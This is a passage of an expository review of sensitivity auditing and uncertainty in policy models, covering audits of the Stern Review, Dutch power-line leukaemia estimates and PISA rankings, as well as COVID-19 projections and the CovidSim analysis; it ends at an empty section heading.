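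The auditors were too harsh in one respect. The 5% and 11% were averages over many runs of the PAGE model, with climate and damage inputs drawn at random, so Stern's team had done an uncertainty analysis from the start. They had held $\delta$ and $\eta$ fixed, but these are partly ethical choices. Nobody can measure how much the present generation owes to people born in 2150. An analyst who draws $\delta$ at random treats a moral disagreement as if it were a measurement error, and a minister can no longer tell which of the two is causing the spread in the results. Showing the result separately for each ethical position would be more useful. One critic whom Saltelli quoted in 2011 came close to separating the ethics from the evidence in this way, concluding that Stern's call for immediate action followed more from his views on fairness between generations than from new facts about the climate.

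Stern's team were open about those views. Replying to earlier critics three years before the audit, Dietz, Hope and colleagues (2007), including Stern, wrote that most people would regard it as unethical to give little weight to the future beyond the next few decades. Dietz and Stern later argued that Nordhaus's own model was consistent with more urgent action. The auditors took this as further evidence for their case, because teams using the same model could reach opposite conclusions largely by choosing different curves to relate temperature to damage, and there was little data to favour any of them.

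A very wide range of possible damage is also a poor argument for delay, because the range includes disasters that people would pay a lot to avoid. The auditors agree that there are strong reasons to act on climate change, but they object to using a cost-benefit model to justify action.

Anderson and colleagues were more hopeful about the technique. They applied global sensitivity analysis to DICE, reusing the runs of an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation so that it took little extra computation. Variance can mislead when results are lopsided, as climate damages often are, so they added a second measure. It is half the area between the distribution curve of results when an input is free to vary and the curve when that input is fixed, averaged over the input's possible values. A score of zero means the result does not depend on the input at all.

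### Power lines and childhood leukaemia

In 2000 the Health Council of the Netherlands reported a fairly consistent association between living near overhead power lines and childhood leukaemia. The ministry asked RIVM, the national public health institute, how many cases the lines would account for if the link were causal. RIVM combined the number of homes in different magnetic field zones with relative risks from international studies. According to Saltelli and colleagues, it estimated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, out of a national total of about 110.

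As an illustration, if living close to the lines doubled the risk for 0.4% of children, the lines would account for 110 × 0.004 / 1.004, or about 0.44 cases. RIVM's calculation relied on many more assumptions, and its report did not state all of them.

In 2012, De Jong and colleagues drew up a list of 35 assumptions. They then held a workshop at which experts, including some from RIVM, corrected and completed the list and ranked the assumptions by their likely influence on the result. Finally, they assessed each assumption's "pedigree", a term from the NUSAP scheme for how well established a number or an assumption is. Assessors score pedigree on a five-point scale against several criteria. For evidence, the scale runs from a large sample of direct measurements down to crude speculation, and for validation, from a comparison with independent measurements down to no check at all.

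The top five assumptions were:

1. The lines' electromagnetic fields cause leukaemia.
2. Power lines are the main reason that some children are more exposed than others.
3. The average level of exposure over a long period is what does the harm.
4. There is a threshold.
5. The current in the year before the cases were counted is representative of the current while the disease was developing.

The most influential assumptions had the weakest pedigree. The experts also thought that the most problematic assumptions were already in the numbers RIVM started with, such as the relative risks it took from epidemiologists. A sensitivity analysis of RIVM's spreadsheet alone could have missed them.

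If the first assumption is false and the link is not causal, the number of extra cases is zero, which lies outside the range of 0.4 to 0.5. This is hardly RIVM's fault, since the ministry had asked what would follow if the link were causal. But the number is misleading when people repeat it without that condition. Saltelli and colleagues do this themselves in the heading of their account, where they write that the lines "cause 0.5 cases" a year and attribute this to the model.

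This is the most convincing of the four audits. RIVM's own experts helped rank the assumptions, so nobody can dismiss the result as the work of a hostile outsider, and the list is specific enough for another group to repeat the exercise.

### The PISA school rankings

From 2000, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tested 15-year-olds every three years under its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) and ranked countries by their scores. In the 2018 round, 79 countries took part. PISA is a measure, not a forecast, but its scores still depend on modelling choices, and governments use the rankings to argue for reform. Araujo, Saltelli and Schnepf criticised PISA in 2017, and Lo Piano and colleagues later set out the case against it under each rule of sensitivity auditing.

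Their strongest point is that the standard error the OECD reports for each country's score covers random variation in which pupils are selected, but not the exclusion of some pupils from selection. Countries may exclude some pupils with special needs and some recent immigrants, and in past rounds a few exceeded the OECD's 5% limit on exclusions. Weaker pupils are also more likely to be absent on the day of the test.

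Suppose a country's pupils would average 500 points on the PISA test if all of them sat it, but the country excludes 5% who would have averaged 400. The reported average rises to about 505. This increase is larger than PISA's published standard error, which is typically around 3 points, and a larger sample would not remove the bias.

The auditors wanted the organisers to vary all such choices together and report each country's position as a range of ranks, such as fifth to twentieth. The OECD publishes ranges of ranks, but they reflect only sampling error. Lo Piano and colleagues say that calls to test how far the rankings depend on modelling choices "have gone unanswered", but the paper they cite for this dates from 2006, so it is not evidence of what the OECD did afterwards. They also complain of a lack of data. This complaint is fairer about the test questions, many of which the OECD keeps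 secret to reuse them, than about pupils' results, which it publishes in large files.

The remaining objections are about purpose. PISA assumes that one international standard can measure the skills pupils need, although a country may do well because its curriculum is different. It also treats education mainly as preparation for economic life. One document for the European Commission went further and calculated how much the EU's GDP would grow if its countries raised their scores, which assumes that higher scores cause growth. The auditors put this under rule 1 because the calculation presents a contestable claim about the purpose of schools as a technical result. A supporter of PISA could reply that nobody has to read the scores that way and that the test's designers are not responsible for every use of them, which is a fair defence of the test but does not justify the GDP figure.

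### A story from 2050

In 2017 Saltelli and Lo Piano audited a plan for feeding the world, written as a story told by a narrator in 2050. The story includes the saving of 438 million hectares of cultivated land mentioned in the previous section.

A modeller's result normally comes with conditions. For example, farmers will need a certain amount of land if crop yields rise by a certain amount and people eat and waste certain amounts. A narrator in 2050 can report the land saved as something that has already happened, and the conditions as events in the plot. Readers may then find the story more credible because it contains a calculated number, and the number more credible because someone seems to be reporting it from experience. But the same people chose both the story and the number, so neither is evidence for the other.

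The number is the easier part to check. World cropland covers roughly 1.5 billion hectares, so if the 20% uncertainty about today's area can go either way, the true area could be anything from 1.2 to 1.8 billion. What this does to the 438 million depends on how the modellers got it:

- If they assumed that the world would need 29% less land than today, the saving would be somewhere between 350 and 526 million hectares.
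- If they worked out the land needed in 2050 separately and subtracted it from today's area, the whole error passes into the answer, and the saving could be anything from 138 to 738 million.

Both ranges leave out every uncertainty about the future, including yields, diets, population and the effects of a warmer climate. "Several hundred million hectares" would have been a defensible way to state the estimate.

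The modellers could defend the story on the grounds that it has to explain who did what, and in which order, to get the world to 2050. A reader can then object that a particular government would never have agreed, which a bare table of hectares would not allow. The modellers might also answer that nobody mistakes a narrator in 2050 for a real witness, and that 438 is simply what the calculation produced. This is a weaker defence, because they could have rounded the number without losing anything.

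A storyline is harder to audit than a number because an analyst can draw a crop yield at random from a range, but no such range exists for a storyline, and changing one event may make later ones impossible. The obvious remedy is to tell more than one story. Saltelli (2016), in *Present challenges in sensitivity analysis*, calls his version of this "quantitative story telling", in which the analyst makes rough calculations within several framings instead of a detailed calculation within one. He gives the example of genetically modified crops, which supporters treat as a question of whether the food is safe to eat and opponents as a question of who holds power over farming. Even a good model of food safety will not settle an argument about power. For a plan to feed the world, one story might be about growing more food and another about who can afford to buy it, and the second might not depend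 on the area farmed at all.

An analyst making rough calculations can choose the framings as selectively as the inputs. Such calculations are also less useful to a ministry that has already decided what it wants and needs to know how much land to set aside.

Food modellers had already lost some support over disputes of this kind. In 2008 *Science* reported that the International Food Policy Research Institute had raised about $460,000 for modelling meant to help policymakers, and that Greenpeace had criticised the models as not "transparent". In 2019 Lo Piano and Robinson examined models of diet and public health and found that modellers tended to choose complex methods when simpler ones were available, rarely compared different types of model, and filled gaps in disease data with educated guesses.

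### How common weak sensitivity analyses are

Four cases are too few to show how modellers usually work, which requires surveys. In 2016, Ferretti, Saltelli and Tarantola reviewed a decade of published research. In a summary for a conference that year, Saltelli reported that only 4 of every 100 papers with a sensitivity analysis used a global one. He also reported that more than 1% of modelling papers had some sensitivity analysis and less than 0.1% had a global one. Together, these figures imply that between 1% and 2.5% of modelling papers had a sensitivity analysis of any kind.

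In 2019 Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers in a range of disciplines and found that 42% failed to explore the possible inputs properly. This figure is not directly comparable with the 96 in 100 from the 2016 review, because the two reviews used different samples and tests. The 2016 review counted papers that used a particular class of method, while the 2019 review counted papers whose method was inadequate.

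Saltelli took part in both reviews, so it is useful to have corroboration from Anderson and colleagues, who describe much the same pattern in climate economics. Researchers there typically changed one or two inputs, often the discount rate, to see how the results changed. Monte Carlo simulation was becoming common, but Anderson and colleagues knew of only three studies that also examined which inputs were responsible for the spread in results. Those studies relied on correlations or regression coefficients, which work poorly when inputs interact.

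Official guidance may be partly to blame for the one-at-a-time analyses that the surveys criticise. In 2003 the US Office of Management and Budget told agencies that sensitivity analysis "usually proceeds by changing one variable or assumption at a time", although it allowed for combinations and required a formal treatment of uncertainty for rules with effects above $1 billion a year. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency went further, preferring methods that let all the other inputs vary too.

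### What officials recommend and what they do

Official interest in the Netherlands followed a scandal in 1999, when newspapers accused RIVM of lies and deceit, and of making overly precise predictions from the "virtual reality" of computer models. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency later adopted NUSAP in its guidance on uncertainty. Jeroen van der Sluijs, who wrote the seven rules with three others, helped to write that guidance.

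The European Commission came to the subject partly through Saltelli, who worked at its Joint Research Centre. At the 2011 seminar he quoted an unnamed insider who thought the Commission's impact assessments, its studies of what a proposed law would do, had structural credibility problems. The Commission had a board to review these assessments, but the insider thought "stronger medicine is needed" for those that relied heavily on models.

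The 2015 edition of the Commission's Better Regulation Toolbox, a manual for the staff who prepare such assessments, included sensitivity auditing, and the November 2021 edition still recommends it. The 2015 text sets out the usual steps of a global sensitivity analysis and recommends that staff involve other people in two of them, deciding which inputs may matter and choosing each input's distribution.

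The Toolbox recommends a sensitivity audit when stakeholders seriously disagree about the nature of the problem. The audit should include a sensitivity analysis and also examine the model's structural assumptions and the choices made in framing the question. The Toolbox warns against "quantification at all costs" and says that some processes are too complex, or the data too limited, for a meaningful prediction. This advice is not binding, but it is unusually frank for a manual whose readers have to produce impact assessments.

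In 2019 SAPEA, which brings together Europe's academies to advise the European Commission, described sensitivity auditing in detail in a report on making sense of science under complexity and uncertainty. Lo Piano and colleagues cite both SAPEA and the Commission as recommending the method.

Examples of officials carrying out an audit are much harder to find. Saltelli and Funtowicz wrote in 2014 that Commission staff were learning the methods, which shows that there were courses. In 2011 Saltelli gave examples of work that the Joint Research Centre had done with other departments. In one, analysts ran QUEST III, a model of the European economy, with 27 sets of parameters, one for each member state at the time, to see how the predicted effects of reforms varied between countries. Others dealt with rules for insurers and the cost of trading securities. These were useful sensitivity analyses,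 but the examples do not show anyone asking whose question the model was used to answer or who might lose from the decision.

Florida has a stricter system for a narrower purpose. Anderson and colleagues note that the auditing process of its Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology requires uncertainty and sensitivity analyses of the proprietary models that applicants submit. Companies must therefore do the technical part of an audit, whereas the Toolbox makes only a recommendation to the staff who use it.

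### How much the audits prove

Saltelli was an author of three of the four audits, and van der Sluijs of the one on power lines. They and their colleagues also picked the cases. Anyone can redo the arithmetic on PISA exclusions or check whether Stern's team varied two inputs together, so who wrote the audits and picked the cases matters less for those findings. Readers have to take more on trust when an audit judges that a modeller used mathematics for show, or that a framing left out the people who mattered, and two auditors might well disagree on such judgements.

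The audits also cannot show how often policy models are faulty, because all four models were already famous or controversial, or had some feature that made them an attractive target. And since the auditors found serious faults every time, it is not clear that they could recognise a good model. They could test this by giving separate teams the same set of models, some with a strong record of prediction and some without, and seeing whether the teams agreed and could identify the models with strong records.

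Nobody appears to have measured whether auditing a model leads to a better decision. The published audits could hardly have done so because they came late: Saltelli and d'Hombres wrote four years after the Stern Review, and de Jong and colleagues nine years after RIVM's second report on power lines. The Commission would be well placed to find out. It could randomly choose which of its model-based impact assessments get a full audit before the decision, then compare the predictions in both groups with what happened a few years later.

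## Pandemic models and the 2020 manifesto

In March 2020, model results and government decisions were only days apart, which left no time for audits like those in the previous section. On 16 March, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if nobody did anything to slow the virus. The Imperial College London team concluded that the only viable strategy was suppression, which means cutting contact between people until each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. The country might have to keep this up until a vaccine arrived, possibly for 18 months or more.

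Politicians often said that they were "following the science". *Challenges on the interaction of models and policy for pandemic control*, by Hadley, Challenor and colleagues, points out that the science gave no single answer and that governments did very different things. In an interview with Tarran (2023), *I would like modellers to be less ambitious in developing monster models*, Andrea Saltelli recalled that charts of infections and deaths filled the television news. He and other scholars in lockdown worried that people were too certain of the numbers.

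Their response, *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020), appeared in *Nature* on 25 June. It set out five principles for readers and modellers: mind the assumptions, the hubris, the framing, the consequences and the unknowns. The 22 authors included a statistician, a philosopher, an economist and several sociologists and historians. One of them, Paolo Vineis, was a professor at Imperial's own School of Public Health.

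"Five ways to ensure that models serve society" does not oppose models, and it praises weather forecasting in particular. Forecasters have checked millions of predictions against the actual weather, and picnickers and airline executives know how to allow for the errors. Epidemic modellers have far fewer chances to check their work.

### Assumptions and irrigated land

Under the first principle, Saltelli and colleagues warn against moving a model from one use to another, where its assumptions may no longer make sense. They also warn against models that need inputs nobody can know, such as John Kay's example of the average number of people in a car decades from now.

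The Imperial report contains an example of a borrowed assumption. Ferguson and colleagues had adapted a simulation built for pandemic influenza. They assumed twice as many contacts per person in schools as elsewhere, because this reproduced the infection rates seen in children in past influenza pandemics. The accuracy of the estimated benefit of closing schools therefore depended partly on whether the new virus spread among children in the same way, which nobody knew in March 2020.

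The manifesto's remedy is a global uncertainty and sensitivity analysis that covers a model's mathematical relationships and boundary conditions (the limits and starting values set from outside the model) as well as its inputs. Three of the 22 authors had done this for forecasts of how much land farmers will irrigate. When they varied population growth, the spread of irrigated areas and the mathematical relationship between the two, the estimates spanned a more than fivefold range.

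The relationship matters because a small change in the form of an equation can have a large effect over several decades. Suppose the population grows by half. Irrigated area also grows by half if it rises in proportion to population, but by 125% if it rises with the square of population. An analyst who varies only the population forecast will miss the second result.

Saltelli and colleagues write that anyone who turns to a model for insight should demand such an analysis, with results that outsiders can access. A minister's staff could request one in a single email, but they would still need someone to judge whether the modellers had chosen sensible ranges.

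### Hubris and the cost of detail

The second principle is about model size. Each process modellers add brings its own parameters, and the uncertainties build up in what the manifesto calls the "uncertainty cascade effect". If a model multiplies four independent factors, each with a standard deviation of 20% of its mean, the result has a standard deviation of about 41% of its mean. With nine such factors, it is about 65%. Saltelli and colleagues ask modellers to seek the best balance between complexity and error, and cite the Yucca Mountain model as their extreme case of imbalance.

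Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues strengthened their claim about model complexity before publication. In their manuscript, *Five ways to make models serve society*, they wrote that adding phenomena may improve a model's predictions but makes quality control harder. In *Nature* they wrote that the predictions "typically become less accurate", and they cited no evidence for "typically". They did cite one case from HIV research, where a simple model that focused on promiscuity proved more reliable than a more involved one based on how often people had sex. However, leaving a factor out of a model only excludes the uncertainty about that factor from the modeller's estimate, without reducing it.

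Superspreading, in which a few people infect many others, is a weaker example. The manifesto presents it as a feature of COVID-19 that surprised analysts, but Ferguson and colleagues had already let infectiousness vary from person to person, with a standard deviation twice the mean. And if superspreading had been missing, adding it would have made the model more complex.

The data requirements of detailed models are a better argument for the principle. Streicher, of the University of Johannesburg, writes that SAGE, the British government's emergency scientific advisory group, focused on models that simulate how a virus passes between people. These models can compare untried policies, but they need extraordinary data, which modellers did not always have during the pandemic.

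Saltelli and colleagues also argue that an engineer has to answer for a bridge that falls down, but large teams build models with such complex feedback loops that nobody answers for a badly wrong prediction.

### Framing and the GENESIS model

Framing is the choice of what question a model answers, for whom, and what it leaves out. The manifesto's example is GENESIS, a model of shoreline erosion. The US Army Corps of Engineers used it to support cost-benefit assessments of projects to replace sand that the sea had washed off beaches. According to Saltelli and colleagues, the cost-benefit model could not realistically predict how waves erode a beach or how well replacing the sand would work, and people could easily manipulate it to make a project look worthwhile. A fairer assessment, they write, would have considered extreme storms, which cause most erosion.

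Suppose new sand costs $20 million and prevents $4 million of damage a year. The project passes a cost-benefit test if ordinary waves take ten years to remove the sand, because the benefit is $40 million, but it fails if a storm removes the sand after three years, because the benefit is then $12 million. An analyst who asks how fast sand drifts away in typical conditions will conclude that the project passes, however carefully they calculate.

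In this example, leaving out storms is a poor physical assumption, which an auditor could catch under rule 2 of sensitivity auditing. There is also a framing problem, because an agency with projects to justify chose a calculation that suited those projects. The manuscript puts more weight on the framing, which it says could serve "the political desire for such projects".

Saltelli and colleagues also object to terms such as "cost–benefit" and "evidence-based policy", which sound neutral but assume a view of what matters. Their example is the value of a statistical life, roughly the cost of averting one death, which can make a political decision look like a technical one. They ask modellers to state the values behind their choices, involve the people affected and offer a plain-language version of the model. They also say that anyone who applies a model to a new use should test it again.

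Pandemic models also had framing problems. Ferguson and colleagues stated that they did not consider the ethical or economic implications of either suppression or a milder strategy. Saltelli told Tarran that people who build models can usually work at home on a laptop, while a worker whose plant closes may lose all their pay. Even an accurate model of deaths and hospital beds will not show this difference.

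### Consequences and two death projections

In the fourth principle, Saltelli and colleagues argue that a published figure with a crisp story attached can push other estimates out of view, along with concerns that are not easily modelled, such as jobs and civil liberties. Spurious precision makes this worse, and they give two projections of deaths as examples.

The 2020 manifesto says that people who hear a figure of 510,000 deaths may assume that the first two digits are reliable. The Imperial team's own tables gave 410,000 to 550,000 when the team varied only $R_0$, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. The team used 2.4 as its standard value and tried values from 2.0 to 2.6.

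Varying $R_0$ gives a narrow range because an epidemic that nobody slows infects most people anyway. With an $R_0$ of 2.4, 81% of the population in the model caught the virus, so a higher value could not add many more infections. In a model where nobody changes their behaviour, however, deaths rise in proportion to the share of infected people who die. The same report put this share at 0.9%, with a 95% interval of 0.4% to 1.4%. That interval alone turns the estimate of 510,000 deaths into a range of about 230,000 to 790,000. Combining the extremes of both parameters gives about 180,000 to 860,000.

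Other modellers' results also covered a wider range than the manifesto gives. A team at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) estimated 250,000 to 470,000 deaths from an unmitigated epidemic in the UK. A table published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) gives 570,000 deaths for England alone, with a range of 150,000 to 1.2 million. Because some modellers gave very wide ranges, the manifesto's complaint applies best to the single figures that reached the public.

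The manifesto's other example is WHO's (2020) announcement on 7 May 2020 that 83,000 to 190,000 people in 47 African countries could die of COVID-19 in the first year if containment failed. Saltelli and colleagues traced the upper figure to a scenario in which the modellers had raised ten uncertain probabilities by 10% each. Neither theory nor data gave any reason to choose 10%, or to treat all ten as equally uncertain. Such an arbitrary choice can have a large effect, since if a result were simply the product of ten such inputs, raising each by 10% would multiply it by 2.6.

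A larger uncertainty lay in the structure of the model. *Reconciling model predictions with low reported cases of COVID-19 in Sub-Saharan Africa* compares projections for Madagascar. The WHO-led analysis projected 1,500 deaths, while another model, which assumed no countermeasures, projected nearly 100,000. The WHO-led team had assumed that local conditions would slow the virus, so that at most 2.6% of the population was at risk of exposure at any one time. Varying the other inputs by 10% would not show how much the projected deaths depended on that assumption.

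Frost (2021) reports 74,619 confirmed deaths across the whole continent by 13 January 2021. This doesn't show that the WHO was wrong, since its figures assumed that containment would fail, and many countries detected few of their cases. The manifesto leaves out the condition about containment and says only that the WHO "predicts up to 190,000 deaths for Africa", which is the same kind of slip that it warns readers about.

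### Unknowns and the right to give no number

The last principle is that experts should say what they do not know. Saltelli and colleagues call this learned ignorance, after the fifteenth-century philosopher Nicholas of Cusa. Much was unknown during the pandemic. For example, the manuscript cites estimates ranging from 5% to 80% for the share of infected people who had no symptoms, which affects how well isolating the sick can work.

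The 2020 manifesto cites Anthony Fauci, the US government epidemiologist, as an example of good conduct because he told a politician that "there is no number-answer to your question". Its bad example is the economists who admitted after the last recession that their models, by design, could not have predicted it. Hiding ignorance limits the options that politicians consider and lets them blame the model when things go wrong.

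Refusing to give a number also has drawbacks. A health minister has to decide how many ventilators to order, and if epidemiologists won't offer a figure, someone less qualified will. Hadley and colleagues describe a middle course, in which policymakers plan for a reasonable worst case while trying not to overreact. This gives the minister something to act on without presenting it as the most likely outcome.

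### What the manifesto adds to the seven rules

The three pages in *Nature* do not mention sensitivity auditing, but most of their content has a counterpart in the seven rules.

| Principle | Closest rules | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Mind the assumptions | 2 (hunt assumptions), 4 (test them early), 7 (thorough sensitivity analysis) | Readers should demand the analysis |
| Mind the hubris | 1 (no rhetorical use of mathematics) | Modellers should balance detail against error |
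| Mind the framing | 5 (transparency), 6 (do the right sums) | Modellers should state their values and explain the model in plain language |
| Mind the consequences | 1, 3 (no false certainty) | A number can crowd other concerns out of a debate |
| Mind the unknowns | 2, 3 | Experts may decline to give a number, and politicians stay accountable |

The manifesto's main change is to divide the work among modellers, politicians and citizens, where the seven rules rely on an auditor. Modellers must not claim more certainty than their models deserve, and politicians must not "offload accountability to models of their choosing". Citizens can also take part. Saltelli and colleagues praise France's *statactivistes*, who challenge official numbers with better ones, and Tomás Pueyo, an engineer and entrepreneur who explained COVID-19 models to the public.

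The manifesto relies on social norms to get its recommendations followed. A norm works when people notice a breach and the offender is penalised, perhaps by losing colleagues' respect. The manifesto doesn't explain how a minister who picks a convenient model would be penalised. It also concedes that guidelines for infectious-disease modelling already reflected these concerns but few modellers had adopted them, which is a reason to doubt that new norms would do better. Florida's requirement that companies analyse the uncertainty in their hurricane models is narrower, but it doesn't depend on goodwill.

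Saltelli later restated the principles in a blog post, *Five lessons to improve how models serve society*. A commenter replied that operational research, the field that applies mathematics to practical decisions, had long discussed these issues and taught them to its students. That may well be true, but ministers in 2020 were mostly not listening to operational researchers.

### An uncertainty analysis of CovidSim

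In February 2021 researchers from Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica in Amsterdam, University College London and other institutions published an analysis of CovidSim, the code behind the Imperial report, that was much like what the manifesto calls for. They reproduced the report's results exactly with the original version, but only in one cloud computing environment, and then did most of their work on the newer open-source release.

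CovidSim has 940 input parameters. Many, including numerous vaccine settings, played no part in the COVID-19 simulations. With advice from the Imperial modellers, the researchers varied 60 inputs and kept 19 for the final analysis. They gave each a range based on data or expert opinion and treated every value in the range as equally likely.

Testing just three values of each of the 19 inputs in every combination would take more than a billion runs. The researchers instead used an adaptive method, which starts with a crude approximation of the model, finds the inputs for which the approximation is furthest from the model's output, and adds runs there. Inputs that make little difference get few runs. This reduced the total to 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios, which they carried out on a supercomputer in Poznań.

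Both scenarios combined isolation of cases, household quarantine, closure of schools and universities, and general social distancing. The last two switched on and off with the number of new intensive-care cases each week:

- In the stricter scenario, $R_0$ was 2.4, and the measures started at 60 cases and stopped at 15.
- In the looser one, $R_0$ was 2.6, and the measures started at 400 cases and stopped at 300.

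The Imperial report had given 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. The mean of the new results was nearly twice as high, and a long tail reached five or six times the report's figure. In the looser scenario, the standard inputs gave 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but other reasonable inputs gave the same number in under 200 days, so a government that saw only the standard run would expect to have much more time than those other inputs implied.

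Early in the epidemic, the most important input was the latent period, the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. Later, the most important inputs were how much social distancing reduced contacts and how long people with symptoms waited before isolating. By their first-order indices, these three inputs accounted for about half of the variance in deaths in the stricter scenario and two thirds in the looser one. Interactions among the 19 inputs accounted for roughly 10% to 20% of the variance.

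The researchers' headline finding was that CovidSim magnifies uncertainty by up to 300%. They divided each standard deviation by its mean, which gave an average of 0.195 for the inputs and 0.61 for deaths in the stricter scenario, a ratio of about three. In the looser scenario the ratio was two. These ratios compare the uncertainty of one average input with the combined effect of 19. A model that only multiplied 19 such inputs together would have a ratio of about five, so the long tail is better evidence of a problem than the 300% figure.

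Actual UK deaths were well above the predictions for the stricter scenario, and the predictions for the looser one did not fit well either. The simulated epidemic also started too slowly. The researchers had held $R_0$, the switching points and the form of the model fixed, and concluded that varying the other inputs was not enough. This supports the manifesto's advice to vary everything uncertain together, including the mathematical relationships, although this method could not have done that for all 940 inputs.

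The study does not test the figure of 510,000, because neither scenario let the epidemic run unchecked. Suppressed epidemics are harder to predict in relative terms. If each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, new cases fall to 12% of their starting level after 20 rounds of infection, but if the average is 1.1, they rise to 670%. A small error in estimating how well people keep their distance can therefore change the prediction from an epidemic that dies out to one that returns. Saltelli and colleagues aimed their criticism at the report's most famous number, but the numbers for the policy it recommended were less reliable.

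Pawson (2020) argues in *The coronavirus response* that such errors are likely because modellers treat behaviour as a fixed response to a rule, while people comply, resist, learn and grow weary. The Imperial team assumed, for example, that 70% of households would comply with case isolation. An analyst can vary that percentage, but it is much harder to simulate people who change their minds over time.

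### Projections and predictions

Epidemic modellers have a standard reply to this kind of criticism, although they have mostly addressed it to other critics. They distinguish a forecast, which states what will happen, from a scenario projection, which states what would happen under certain conditions. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* explains that a projection usually gives no probability that its conditions will come true. Marc Baguelin, who co-wrote the Imperial report, similarly warned against lumping projections and worst cases together as "forecasts" at a workshop described in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*.

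On this view, the projection of 510,000 deaths was not wrong just because fewer people died. It assumed no control measures and no spontaneous change in behaviour, a condition Ferguson and colleagues called "unlikely". *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* makes the same argument against Vikram Patel, a Harvard professor who had complained of "mountains of dead bodies" in early models. Those totals were worst cases without any intervention, and a dire prediction can itself reduce deaths by frightening people into staying at home.

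Hulme, a critic of government by models, accepts part of this. He writes in *Why Governing Pandemics Using Models is Dangerous* that it would be a little disingenuous to say the predictions were wrong, since most modellers stress that they are describing scenarios. He adds that some media outlets prefer dramatic numbers.

The manifesto responds that thought experiments are useful but "should not be treated as predictions". This accepts the modellers' distinction between exploring and forecasting, and asks them to keep it clear when their results are used outside research. In the comments under *Five lessons to improve how models serve society*, Saltelli wrote that he did not believe modellers ignore this distinction. He suggested that results get over-interpreted partly because developers understand their models much better than users do.

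The Imperial team stated the condition in their report but then wrote "we would predict approximately 510,000 deaths", which made the distinction hard to keep. A reader could understandably remember the prediction and forget the condition.

A projection also can't be proved wrong if its condition never comes about. No country will do nothing during a lethal epidemic, so a projection of deaths without intervention can't be checked directly. Modellers can still rerun the simulation with the measures governments took and compare the results with the deaths that followed. The CovidSim researchers did something close to this, and the model performed poorly, though they noted that the Imperial team had never claimed it would match the death counts of the coming months.

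Experts disagree about whether to publish long-range scenarios. *Supporting COVID-19 policy-making with a predictive epidemiological multi-model warning system* describes a consortium that released only short-term forecasts, because it saw no meaningful way to estimate the uncertainty of a scenario lasting months and found "what-if" results hard to explain to non-experts. John Beddington, a former UK chief scientific adviser, took the opposite view in *Disease transmission and control modelling at the science–policy interface*, using the 2009 influenza pandemic to argue that scenarios are the most suitable tool when many inputs are unknown. The consortium's policy avoids misleading anyone, but a government choosing between strategies in March 2020 needed to know what each might lead to by the autumn.

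Openness is another defence. Two months before the manifesto appeared, Hellewell, Funk and Eggo (2020) replied to two critics of their contact-tracing model in *On the fallibility of simulation models in informing pandemic responses*. They had published their code, and they welcomed the critics' rerunning it with other inputs. They also admitted that they had been optimistic in assuming that 15% of transmission happened before symptoms appeared, since a newer estimate put it at around 45%. But they objected that the critics had quoted only half of their conclusion, omitting that tracing could make an outbreak easier to control. The modellers had already followed the manifesto's advice, but the critics still left out the caveat.

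### Deciding before the uncertainty shrinks

The strongest argument for the modellers is that governments could not wait. Hadley and colleagues write that early action can save many lives, but that the earlier a government acts, the less it knows. Delay may also make an outbreak cost more to control. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that the infections that started the epidemic had doubled every five days. At that rate, infections would grow about 18-fold during three weeks spent on a better analysis.

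More precision might not have changed the decision either. The Imperial team found that even the best of the milder strategies would need at least eight times as many hospital beds as the country could provide. Even if they had overestimated demand fivefold, the hospitals would still have overflowed. When they varied $R_0$ and the fatality rate, the relative effectiveness of the policies hardly changed. The case against the milder strategies was therefore much firmer than the estimate of deaths, a possibility that the manifesto does not discuss. How long to keep schools and workplaces closed was harder to decide, because it depended on people's behaviour and on costs that the model left out.

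When Tarran asked whether urgency excused the modellers, Saltelli answered "both yes and no". He said the situation was urgent, but that everything seems to be urgent, including the regulation of pesticides and artificial intelligence, so an exemption for emergencies would cover most of the cases that matter. He also thought some governments had followed whichever science suited them. This is a fair warning about politicians, but it does not help a modeller who has only four days decide which checks to skip.

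Reporting the uncertainty that modellers have already calculated is a check that takes almost no time. Several members of the Imperial team, including Neil Ferguson, later agreed that this had often been done badly. *Communicating uncertainty in epidemic models* (McCabe, Kont and colleagues, 2021) shows how a standard chart can mislead. Modellers often plot the median of many simulated epidemics for each day. If half of the simulations peak in April and half in June, the median may never rise very high, even though every simulated epidemic would fill the hospital wards.

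They suggest plotting the individual simulations and reporting the quantity that matters for the decision. In their example, one policy brings in restrictions on fixed dates and the other does so when intensive care starts to fill up. The median curves look very similar, but with 1,500 beds available, hospitals run out of beds in 50% of the simulations under the first policy and 70% under the second, though the shortages are shorter under the second. An official can use those percentages without understanding the model.

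A full global sensitivity analysis takes longer, but modellers can do much of it before an emergency. Hadley and colleagues recommend developing models and agreeing on triggers for action in advance, since there may be no time after an outbreak begins. CovidSim grew out of an influenza model that Ferguson and others published in 2006, so governments had 14 years to fund a study of which inputs mattered.

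## Research since 2021 on complexity, uncertainty and confident language

The manifesto stated, without citing general evidence, that adding detail to a model typically makes its predictions less accurate. Four of its 22 authors later helped test whether adding detail makes a model's estimates more uncertain, and found that it usually does. The two claims differ because a model with a wider range of results can still be closer to the truth.

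### Why detail can widen the range

Each process that modellers add to a model brings new uncertain inputs, as the manifesto noted, and these can also interact with the old ones. Puy and Saltelli (2022), in *Mind the hubris*, give the number of possible interactions among $k$ inputs as $2^k - k - 1$. That makes 4 interactions for three inputs, 11 for four, 26 for five and 1,013 for ten. (They print 1,024 for ten inputs, which is $2^{10}$ without the subtraction.)

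In most models only a few inputs and interactions have much effect, so how the inputs combine matters more than how many there are. Suppose a project has four independent costs, each averaging $1 million with a standard deviation of 20%. The total averages $4 million with a standard deviation of only 10%, because high costs and low costs tend to offset each other. Multiplying four such inputs gives a standard deviation of about 41%, as in the previous section. Adding more independent costs of the same kind would lower the total's percentage standard deviation further.

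### Effective dimension

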